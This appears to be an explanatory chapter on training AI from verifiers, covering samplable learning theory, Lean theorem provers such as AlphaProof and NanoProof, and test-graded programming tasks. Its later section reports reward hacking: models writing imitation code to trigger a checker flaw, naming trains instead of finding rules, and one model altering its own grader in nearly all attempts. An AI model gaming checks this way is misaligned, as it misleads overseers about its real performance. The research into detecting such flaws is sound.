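The conjecture is unproven, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, one could efficiently draw random members of any set that has an efficient membership test. Blanc and colleagues did prove the conjecture relative to a random oracle, even for generators that can query the membership test. The conjecture is stronger than the common assumption that no general method can turn membership tests into samplers, because an explicit evasive set must have no efficient sampler, not even one designed for that set.

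If the target distribution is uniform over an evasive set, any efficient generator's distribution differs from it by at least

$$1 - \varepsilon - \frac{k}{|H|},$$

which is close to the maximum of 1. A high score on generated examples then says almost nothing about accuracy on the target.

### Two kinds of learnability

Blanc and colleagues use evasive sets to compare two definitions of learning. In standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner receives labelled examples from an unknown distribution and must usually find a rule that is accurate on that distribution. It must succeed on every distribution, including those that nobody could efficiently sample from. *Samplable* PAC learning requires success only on distributions that an efficient generator can produce.

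The first comparison, of how many examples a learner needs, requires no unproven assumptions. The class to be learned contains every function that is 0 outside an evasive set $H$, with arbitrary values inside it. If the examples are spread evenly over $H$, each one gives only its own label, so the learner needs a number of examples proportional to the size of $H$, which is exponential. If the examples come from an efficient generator, the learner can store every label it sees and answer 0 for everything else. The generator almost never produces members of $H$ outside a list of $k$ strings, so about $k/\varepsilon$ examples reduce the error to around $\varepsilon$.

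The functions in this comparison are too complex for any efficient program to compute. The second comparison concerns running time. It replaces the arbitrary functions with pseudorandom ones, which are easy to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. If one-way functions and explicit evasive sets both exist, learning the pseudorandom functions takes more than polynomial time under the standard definition but only polynomial time under the samplable one.

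In both comparisons, the successful learner only memorizes. It would score almost perfectly on any test set from an efficient generator. On random members of $H$, however, it would almost always answer 0, which would be wrong about half the time if the labels are pseudorandom.

Learning can become hard abruptly as the generator of the examples grows. For every size $s$, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of functions that can be learned from polynomially many examples if the generator has at most $s$ gates, but that takes exponentially many if the generator can be about $n \log s$ times larger. For strings of $n = 100$ bits and $s = 1{,}000{,}000$ gates, this factor is about 2,000, ignoring constants. A model can therefore do well on data from every generator up to one size and still fail on data from a larger one.

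*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) implicitly contains an earlier separation between the two definitions. Xiao constructed an oracle relative to which one can efficiently learn every function with small circuits from examples produced by an efficient generator, but not from examples drawn from a certain distribution that nobody can efficiently sample. Blanc and colleagues point out that one-way functions do not exist relative to this oracle. If one-way functions exist in the real world, as most cryptographers believe, Xiao's separation is weak evidence about it. The random-oracle result does not have this weakness, because one-way functions exist relative to a random oracle.

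### Whether such instances arise in practice

Instances that no efficient process can produce may never arise in practice. Xiao argues that, according to the strong Church–Turing thesis, efficient computation can simulate every physical process, so any real source of examples is an efficient sampler. Blanc and colleagues make the same argument and quote Impagliazzo's remark that real life would presumably not "solve intractable problems just to give us a hard time". On this view, a learner is good enough if it fails only on distributions that cannot be sampled efficiently.

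The objection does not apply to Pessiland, where hard instances are easy to produce and only their solutions are missing. It is stronger for evasive sets, but it assumes that the world has no more computing power than the generator used for training. A process that has run for years on many computers may be efficient in theory and still require far more computation than a generator can use when it must produce millions of examples. Blanc and colleagues treat samplability as a minimum requirement for realistic distributions, not as a full description of them.

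Impagliazzo also immediately questioned his own remark. He was writing about Heuristica, where the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to come up with it. Suppose solving a problem always takes twice as long as coming up with it, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem took time $T$ to find, the second appears after $3T$, the third after $9T$ and the eleventh after about $59{,}000T$. Each problem takes only three times as long to solve as the one before, but the sequence soon becomes infeasible.

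His other example is computer chip design. An algorithm that checks whether a circuit computes the right function might work on most circuits but fail on the ones engineers want, which are the smallest that do the job. These circuits are rare and seem to take exponential time to find. In both examples, the hard instances come from earlier searches for solutions, so a generator that skips those searches may never produce them.

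The people who train a model may not have an efficient sampler for the target distribution, even if one exists. They might instead collect a limited number of real examples and train a generative model to produce more. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) show in *PAC Learning to Sample* that this can fail. Assuming that a certain kind of digital signature is secure, they construct a family of sets in which one can efficiently find a set that fits labelled examples. Given a set's description, one can also efficiently draw random members and count its members. But no efficient algorithm that sees only random members of an unknown set can learn to produce new ones with nearly the right distribution.

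Digital signatures show how a task can be checked but not sampled with solutions. Anyone can check a signed message with the public key, and an observer may collect thousands of signed messages. The owner of the secret key can sign new messages quickly, but if the scheme is secure, the observer cannot produce any new ones.

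## Theorem proving in Lean: training from a checker without solutions

Mathematics has far more problems than computer-checkable solved examples. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that Mathlib, the main library for the proof language Lean, contains about 255,000 proofs. People wrote them over many years, and they cover only part of known mathematics. Developers therefore also train models on statements without proofs. The model writes its own proofs, and training uses whether Lean accepts them in place of a known solution.

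### Lean as a verifier

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking takes so many steps that people leave it to software such as Lean.

A Lean user writes a statement as code and then proves it with a series of commands called tactics. At each point Lean shows the goals that remain open. A tactic replaces a goal with zero or more new ones. To prove that $0 + n = n$ for every natural number $n$, for example, one can use the induction tactic, which leaves two goals:

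- $0 + 0 = 0$
- if $0 + k = k$, then $0 + (k+1) = k+1$

The proof is finished when no goals remain. A small program called the kernel then checks the whole proof. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the developer of one of Lean's independent checkers recommends also running several of these checkers, in case the kernel has a bug.

Finding a proof of at most $n$ symbols is a search problem like those in earlier sections, and deciding whether such a proof exists is NP-complete for standard logical systems. Without a length limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof.

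Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. A Xena blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a, b, c$ and all $n \geq 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. This mistake matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether Fermat's theorem is true, but it does little harm in training, because the faulty version is still a precise problem and Lean will never accept a wrong proof of it.

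### The training loop

Training from a verifier repeats five steps:

1. **Propose.** The training program draws a statement from a collection, and the model writes one or more attempted proofs.
2. **Check.** Lean accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. **Keep or reward.** The program stores the accepted proofs, or gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
4. **Update.** It adjusts the model's parameters to make the accepted proofs more probable.
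5. **Repeat.** The updated model tries again and may now prove statements that were out of reach before.

The simplest version of steps 3 and 4 is filtering, also known as expert iteration. It discards the rejected attempts and uses the rest as ordinary supervised training data. Alfarano and colleagues did this when they trained their model further on 1,000 of its own verified Lyapunov functions.

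Policy-gradient learning instead makes a small update after each batch of attempts. In its basic form, with $B$ attempts, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} V_b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x_b).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the proof $y$ for the statement $x$, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $V_b$ is 1 if Lean accepts attempt $b$ and 0 otherwise. Rejected attempts add nothing to the sum, so the update is the same as one small step of supervised training on the accepted proofs. After this step, filtering can train for many more steps on the same proofs and reuse them in later rounds, while policy-gradient learning draws new attempts from the updated model.

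Many policy-gradient methods also learn from failures by subtracting the average success rate from $V_b$. If the model proves a statement in 1% of attempts, a success counts as +0.99 and a failure as −0.01; at a success rate of 90%, they count as +0.1 and −0.9. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used Lean's verdicts as rewards for this kind of online reinforcement learning. Kripner and Straka's prover is closer to filtering, since it stores its successful proofs and draws training examples from them.

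### The cost of rare success

Neither method learns anything from a batch in which every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
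| 4,600,000 | 99% |

On average, the first success takes a million attempts. At one second per attempt, one machine would take about twelve days to produce a single training example.

Success rates this low can easily arise. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each right with probability 1/2, an attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Raising the probability per step to 70% increases the success rate to about one in 1,250.

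**Pretraining on human work** raises the success rate before the loop begins. Kripner and Straka first trained their network on ten billion tokens (pieces of words) of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. They consider this phase necessary because even writing valid and varied tactics is difficult. Their loop therefore needs solved examples to get started, although it needs no proofs of the statements it trains on.

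A model can learn from **easier variants** of a target statement that it cannot yet prove. If the target concerns every $n$, a variant might be the case $n = 2$, the same statement with an added assumption, or a lemma that a proof might use. A model that fails a million times on the target may prove one of these variants in a third of its attempts.

A language model can add to the supply of statements by translating problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean or by varying existing ones, and neither requires a proof. Some of these statements will be false, but a prover can still use them if it also tries to find disproofs, which Lean can check just as it checks proofs. One could also generate theorems by applying rules of logic at random and recording the results. Every theorem made this way has a proof, but most are of little interest, such as $n + 0 + 0 = n$.

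**Partial credit** uses feedback given before the proof is finished. Suppose Lean could report at each of the 20 steps whether the model had chosen correctly. The model would then need about two tries per step, or 40 in total, instead of a million complete attempts. Lean's actual feedback is weaker because it rejects invalid tactics immediately but accepts valid ones even when they don't lead to a proof. Some provers therefore train a critic, a network that estimates how far a goal is from being proved.

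**Search** uses these estimates to choose which goals to work on next. It can also prove separate goals independently. If a theorem splits into two goals and the model proves each in one attempt out of a thousand, it needs about a million attempts to prove both at once, but only about 2,000 to prove them one at a time. Provers search this way both in training and on new problems.

### What a model's own proofs overrepresent

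A model's accepted proofs come mostly from problems it already solves often. Let $P(x)$ be the share of attempts devoted to statement $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that an attempt at it succeeds. The statement's share of the accepted proofs is

$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)\,p(x)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

This is the formula for the bias of planted instances, with the success rate in place of the number of solutions. Suppose the model's success rate is 20% per attempt on half of its statements and 1% on the other half. Then the easier half supplies 20 of every 21 accepted proofs, or 95%. Statements that the model cannot yet prove supply no training examples.

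Keeping only one proof per statement reduces the bias. After 256 attempts at each statement, the collection would contain proofs for nearly all of the easier half of the statements and about 92% of the harder half. But each new proof takes more attempts as the remaining statements get harder.

Kripner and Straka address this by changing which statements the model attempts. After some initial trials, their program lowers the weight of statements that the model has proved several times in a row and of those it has never proved. It does the same for statements with a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists. The model then works mostly on statements it can sometimes prove. The program also mixes human-written proofs into the training data, which makes training more stable.

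A similar bias affects the kind of proof a model learns to write. If it usually proves inequalities by long calculation, most of its accepted proofs will be long calculations, and training on these reinforces that method even if a shorter argument exists.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had earlier learned chess and Go through self-play. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs, and each one that Lean verified became training data. It worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad.

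AlphaProof kept training during the contest by generating variations of each problem and learning from the proofs it found for them. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem this way, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

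People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The result therefore shows what training and search combined can do with a large amount of computation. The announcement includes no test of how well the systems would have done with the same computation but without the extra training on variations.

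### Provers of 2025 and 2026

Kripner and Straka's NanoProof follows AlphaProof's search method on a much smaller scale. One network both proposes tactics and acts as the critic. The reward for a finished proof is $-d$, where $d$ is the number of levels in its tree of goals, which favors short proofs that split into independent parts. A clean-up procedure removes unnecessary tactics from the proofs before the network trains on them, and it shortened 59% of proofs longer than one tactic. NanoProof also renames variables and reorders assumptions at random, which changes the example but keeps the proof valid.

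The loop used about 97,000 machine-translated statements and ran for 45 hours on eight graphics processors and two more machines for Lean. The best version then solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of olympiad and undergraduate problems, with up to 16 attempts at each. Kripner and Straka estimate that this took less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. NanoProof cannot yet handle problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers lacked the resources to test most parts of the design separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

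Provers built on large language models score much higher on the same test, according to the figures Kripner and Straka collected.

| Prover | Method | MiniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | small network, search tactic by tactic | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | large language model, search tactic by tactic | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | large language model, writes whole proofs | 88.1% |
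| Seed-Prover | large language model, writes proofs with much use of Lean's feedback | 99.6% |

The systems used different numbers of attempts and amounts of search, so small differences in their results mean little. Training the starting model of BFS-Prover-V2 also took about a thousand times as much computation as all of NanoProof's training. That model's developers did not disclose its training text, so outsiders cannot check whether the text included the test problems.

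Contest results improved quickly after AlphaProof. According to Lean's published timeline, Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad and ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached silver, both using Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned in training to call tools such as Lean while working on a proof, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

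### The mathematical results of 2026

In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the proof followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument, so the model had a human proof to work from. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the 13 million lines of code, but he succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

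There was no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, to follow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

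The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took months to find and about a day to check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how it was checked. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem.

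The communities' statement covers the proof but not how Anthropic trained Claude, so the result alone cannot show how much of the model's ability came from training with Lean and how much from human mathematical writing. Alpöge also contributed substantially. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's mathematical results of October, most of which came from a single prompt. About 45% of the 722 papers in that OpenAI release came with Lean code, by Buzzard's count. This shows that OpenAI used Lean to check results, but not whether it used Lean in training.

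More is known about how the specialized provers were trained. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025 but released no data or runnable code. The developers of several other provers have released the trained networks without the training data, while Kripner and Straka released everything.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training from a verifier gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) summarizes experiments supporting each view, mostly with language models trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

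In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training by counting how many problems each solved at least once in $k$ attempts. In many cases the trained model solved more problems only when $k$ was small, and the original model often solved more when $k$ was large. This suggests that training concentrated the model on solutions it could already find and made some rarer ones less likely.

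For example, suppose a model solves half of the problems in 20% of attempts and the other half in 1%. Training then raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The bias towards easy problems in a model's own solutions would push it in this direction.

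By contrast, Yuan et al. (2025) and Wu et al. (2025) found that language models can learn through such training to combine skills they acquired in pretraining. It remains unclear whether they can also acquire entirely new skills. Foster et al. showed theoretically that, in many settings, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the original model already has a reasonable probability of producing good solutions.

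Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A program that types random symbols would eventually write a proof of any provable theorem, so eventual success with unlimited attempts cannot be the standard. Raising a success rate from $10^{-6}$ to 1/2 could be called sharpening, but at one attempt per second it shortens the expected search from twelve days to a few seconds. Every Lean proof, including any proof of the Riemann hypothesis, combines steps from a fixed set of logical rules. A prover that learns only to combine existing skills is therefore not limited in which theorems it can prove in principle, though it may be limited in how quickly it can prove them.

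Yue and colleagues' finding is good evidence that the training they examined narrows what a model tries. It is weaker evidence about systems like AlphaProof, which also use search and easier variants of a problem to find proofs that the model would almost never write unaided.

### When a verifier can teach the intermediate steps

A verifier judges the whole solution and does not tell the model which steps made it succeed. Barzilai and colleagues study when a model can still learn the right steps. In their setting, the model already has a collection of basic operations, which they call tasks, and must learn which one to use at each step. They define the task-advantage ratio of a task at a given step as

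$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{task chosen at this step})}{\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{task not chosen at this step})}.$$

They prove that training makes a choice more likely when $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. With filtering, this follows from Bayes' rule. If the model chooses the task with probability $q$, the share of accepted solutions that contain it is

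$$q' = \frac{\rho q}{\rho q + 1 - q}.$$

For $q = 1/2$ and $\rho = 2$, this share is 2/3. If the ratio stays at 2 and each new model exactly imitates the accepted solutions, the share rises to 4/5 in the next round and 8/9 in the round after that.

When the correct choice has a clear advantage at every step, the model converges to the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without such an advantage, learning can take exponential time. For example, suppose a yes/no question takes 30 steps to answer, with two options at each step, and any mistake makes the final answer random, so a wrong sequence is still right half the time. If the model starts by choosing at random, the correct choice at one step makes a right final answer only $1 + 2^{-29}$ times as likely as the wrong choice does. That advantage, about two in a billion, is far too small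 to detect among the answers that are right by luck.

Lean avoids this problem because it rejects any proof with an invalid step. If every proof of a theorem needs a certain step, that step's ratio is infinite. The difficulty is then finding any proof that Lean accepts.

Pretraining can affect which method a model ends up learning, as well as how quickly it learns. Suppose a two-step task has a correct method that always works and a shortcut that gives the right answer 60% of the time, and that mixing steps from the two always fails. If the starting model chooses the correct method's step 20% of the time at each point, attempts that begin with the correct method succeed 20% of the time, while attempts that begin with the shortcut succeed 48% of the time (80% of 60%). Training then favours the shortcut, and accuracy settles at 60%. If the model starts at 50% instead, the success rates are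 50% and 30%, and training leads to the correct method.

These theorems are about combining operations the model already has, so they cannot show that training creates new ones. The mathematical model also draws attempts for each problem until one succeeds, so its count of updates leaves out most of the computation when the success probability $p$ is small, since each accepted solution takes about $1/p$ attempts.

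### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method that needs no training and is almost optimal, in one sense, for any task with a fast verifier. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time. The verifier checks each answer the programs produce, and the search stops at the first correct one.

Suppose the best program for the task, $A$, has length $\ell(A)$ and takes $T_A(x)$ steps to solve and check instance $x$. Since $A$ receives a share $2^{-\ell(A)}$ of the time, the search takes at most

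$$T_U(x) \leq 2^{\ell(A)}\, T_A(x)$$

steps, as Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, explain. The factor $2^{\ell(A)}$ does not depend on the instance. If P = NP, Levin's method therefore already finds satisfying assignments for all satisfiable formulas in polynomial time, although nobody knows which program does the work. Kosoy and Appel's brute-force procedure also tries all short programs, but it needs solved examples to compare them, whereas Levin's checks answers to the very instance it is trying to solve.

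The constant makes the method useless on its own. For a program of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the constant is roughly $10^{301}$.

Ray Solomonoff observed that experience can shorten the search. Someone who has solved similar problems can describe a useful program briefly by referring to parts they already know, and each bit cut from the description halves the search. Achille and Soatto prove a version of this for language models. The logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data and the solution share, so 30 shared bits can make the search a billion times faster. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts is like a search with about 20 bits left to find, and training that raises its success rate to one in a thousand leaves about ten.

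They also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that generates the tasks. A model can therefore learn little from a very simple generator of practice problems, however many problems the generator produces.

With unlimited computing time, a system can solve every solvable problem by brute force without learning anything. Achille and Soatto therefore argue that researchers should measure success per unit of time or computation. By that standard, AlphaProof's proofs from the 2024 Olympiad, some of which took three days, count for less than if the system had found them within the contestants' nine hours.

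## Programming tasks graded by tests: when the checker errs

Lean is designed never to accept a wrong proof. Most programming tasks have a weaker checker, a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, ranks tests below proof checkers as a source of feedback because tests can expose a wrong program but never confirm a correct one. Correctness on all inputs resembles a "no" answer to an NP problem, because a single failing input disproves it but nobody knows how to give a short proof of it for every correct program.

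### How many accepted programs are correct

Suppose a model solves a problem in a share $p$ of its attempts. The tests accept every correct program and also a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the false-positive rate. Of all attempts, a share $p$ is correct and passes, and a share $f(1-p)$ is wrong and passes. The share of accepted programs that are correct, known as the precision, is therefore

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

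The table shows the precision of tests that let through 1% of wrong programs.

| Solve rate $p$ | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts and the tests pass 1% of wrong programs, a million attempts produce 1,000 correct programs and 9,990 wrong ones that pass. The same tests are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where a trainer most needs new solutions. For 90% of the passing programs to be correct at this solve rate, the tests could pass only about one in 9,000 wrong programs.

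If a model keeps trying until a program passes, that program is correct with the probability in the table, no matter how many attempts it took. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines this problem for methods that generate many answers and use unit tests or language models to pick one.

The false-positive rate can also change with the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring the error rates whenever the model changes.

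Solved examples obtained by filtering contain these errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 5,016 accepted solutions from a programming model's training data and confirmed that at least 324 (6.5%) were wrong.

### HardTests

Contest problems show why good tests are hard to write. Suppose the task is to add up the distances from every point of a tree-shaped network to its root. A naive program follows each path separately, which takes about a million steps on a random tree with 100,000 points but about five billion if the points form a single chain. The program would pass random tests even though it is far too slow for the chain.

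He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used GPT-4o to produce tests for 26,600 contest problems, a collection they call HardTests. Their method has four steps:

1. The language model writes ten small inputs directly. It also writes programs that generate larger random inputs, with a separate program for each type of answer if the answers fall into types such as "yes" and "no".
2. It describes plausible but flawed solutions, works out when they would fail or run too slowly, and writes programs that generate such inputs.
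3. It writes another program that discards inputs that break the problem's rules.
4. Up to eight correct programs written by people compute the expected outputs. The tests are kept only if two of these programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

He and colleagues compared their tests with two earlier collections, CodeContests and TACO, using official verdicts on the same programs. The next table gives the precision on problems at level four or above on a seven-level difficulty scale. The human-written programs come from a different selection of problems.

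| Author of the programs | CodeContests | TACO | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 11% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 24% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 63% | 82% |
| People | 57% | 62% | 64% |

On the easiest problems, all three collections had precision above 92% even for the smallest model. The study does not report false-positive rates, but one can estimate them by assuming a solve rate. If the smallest model solved 1% of the harder problems, TACO's tests accepted about 4% of the model's wrong programs and HardTests accepted about 0.8%.

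Precision was higher for stronger models on the same problems, as the formula predicts. He et al. point to another cause, which is that small test inputs do not catch slow programs. Of the language models' wrong programs, 30% failed because they were too slow, compared with 15% of people's wrong programs. With the ten directly written inputs alone, precision was only 8% for the smallest model on the harder problems, so most of the improvement came from the generator programs.

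To measure the effect on training, they trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and evaluated each version on 105 new problems.

| Model | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

There are only 105 problems, so the differences in the first column amount to one to three problems. The gain over ten attempts is larger, with 68 problems solved instead of 60, but it comes from a single comparison.

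HardTests also depends on solved examples. Only 68% of the problems He et al. collected came with a correct program, and they discarded the rest because they could not compute the expected outputs without one. The method therefore cannot build a checker for a problem that nobody has solved.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A model can learn even when precision is low. Suppose a model starts with a solve rate of 0.1%, the tests accept a random 1% of its wrong programs, and each new model exactly imitates the accepted programs. The solve rate is 9% after one round, 91% after two, and 99.9% after three. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong programs by $1/f$, here 100. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a general condition for random errors: training improves a model if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and makes it worse if the checker accepts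 them less often.

The outcome changes if every wrong program that passes the tests uses the same trick, and that trick always passes. The false-positive rate before training is still 1%. After one round, 9% of the programs are correct and 91% use the trick. All of them now pass, so the tests no longer separate correct programs from wrong ones, and the solve rate stays at 9%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors mostly slowed training. In other runs, the checker also accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model usually put it before a sensible calculation, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When it was "python", the model learned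 to write imitation code with a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy with a correct checker was 85.6%. These accuracy figures are from *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

Models also find errors in checkers that nobody planted. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for the trains in the example. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the test but doesn't explain why those trains go east. This happened 40 times on the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 times on the ten harder ones. It occurred only in models trained against verifiers, such as GPT-5, and not in models without such training,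 such as GPT-4o.

Those models differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, each with a different checker. With the original checker, a gap opened between the model's score and its success at finding real rules. The gap stayed close to zero when the checker renamed the trains before testing the rule.

Gupta and Joshi summarize a programming experiment by Wu and Tang in which the model could alter the program that graded it. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

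The records of a training run do not show when the tests have accepted a wrong program, because it gets the same verdict as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers. A trainer therefore needs some independent check to find them.

### Errors in ordinary test suites

Many flawed test suites contain no single trick that works on every task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python tasks. One group received rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the suspicious programs they accepted were wrong. But on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly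 accepted programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the tests.

Tests can also reject correct programs. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks in which a model must repair a reported fault in real software. Two language models searched the tests for errors, and an error counted only if running the code confirmed it. The researchers found that 26% of the distinct repairs that passed were wrong. In 55% of the tasks, the tests rejected at least one correct repair, for example because they required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

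Tests that reject correct repairs can make an easy task look hard. In a sample of the original collection, 74% of the tasks that a model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one case, adding a sentence to the task's description raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight. A success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a task is beyond a model's abilities.

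Zhang and colleagues then trained models on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited ones of similar difficulty. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong repairs made no detectable difference.

These results fit Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. Measuring the false-positive rate before training is not enough to determine whether the model can do this.

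Wrongly accepted programs distort evaluations whether or not they affect training. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software repairs. The new tests rejected one in five repairs that had passed the original tests, and the best system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task suitable:

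- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** one can check many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** one can rank solutions by how good they are.

Wei does not claim that checking is always easy. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and it takes years to find out whether a new diet works. Preparing an answer key for a mathematics contest or tests for a programming problem can make checking easier. The HardTests results show that this preparation can take a lot of work and may require a correct solution.

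Factoring is a difficult case for the law. It meets the first four conditions perfectly, since one multiplication checks an answer. But if factoring is hard on average, no efficient training will produce a model that factors large RSA numbers. Factoring fails the fifth condition because a wrong guess gives almost no information about how to improve it. Wei suggests turning yes/no verdicts into a continuous reward by averaging over many examples, but the average is still zero if every attempt fails.

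A more general objection is that checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Numbers with exactly two prime factors are a less extreme case. They are easy to make by multiplying two primes, but the only known general way to recognize them is essentially to factor them.

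One reply is that these examples compare two different tasks. Usually, someone receives a problem and must either find a solution or check one. In the halting example, the producer may choose any program, while the checker must handle every program. The same freedom to choose is why planting can produce solved examples of problems that nobody can solve.

The person checking can also reject anything unclear. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject every program that doesn't obviously halt, or require a proof that it does. This makes checking easy again, but some programs that do halt will be rejected. Lean works this way, since it checks the proof it receives instead of searching for one.

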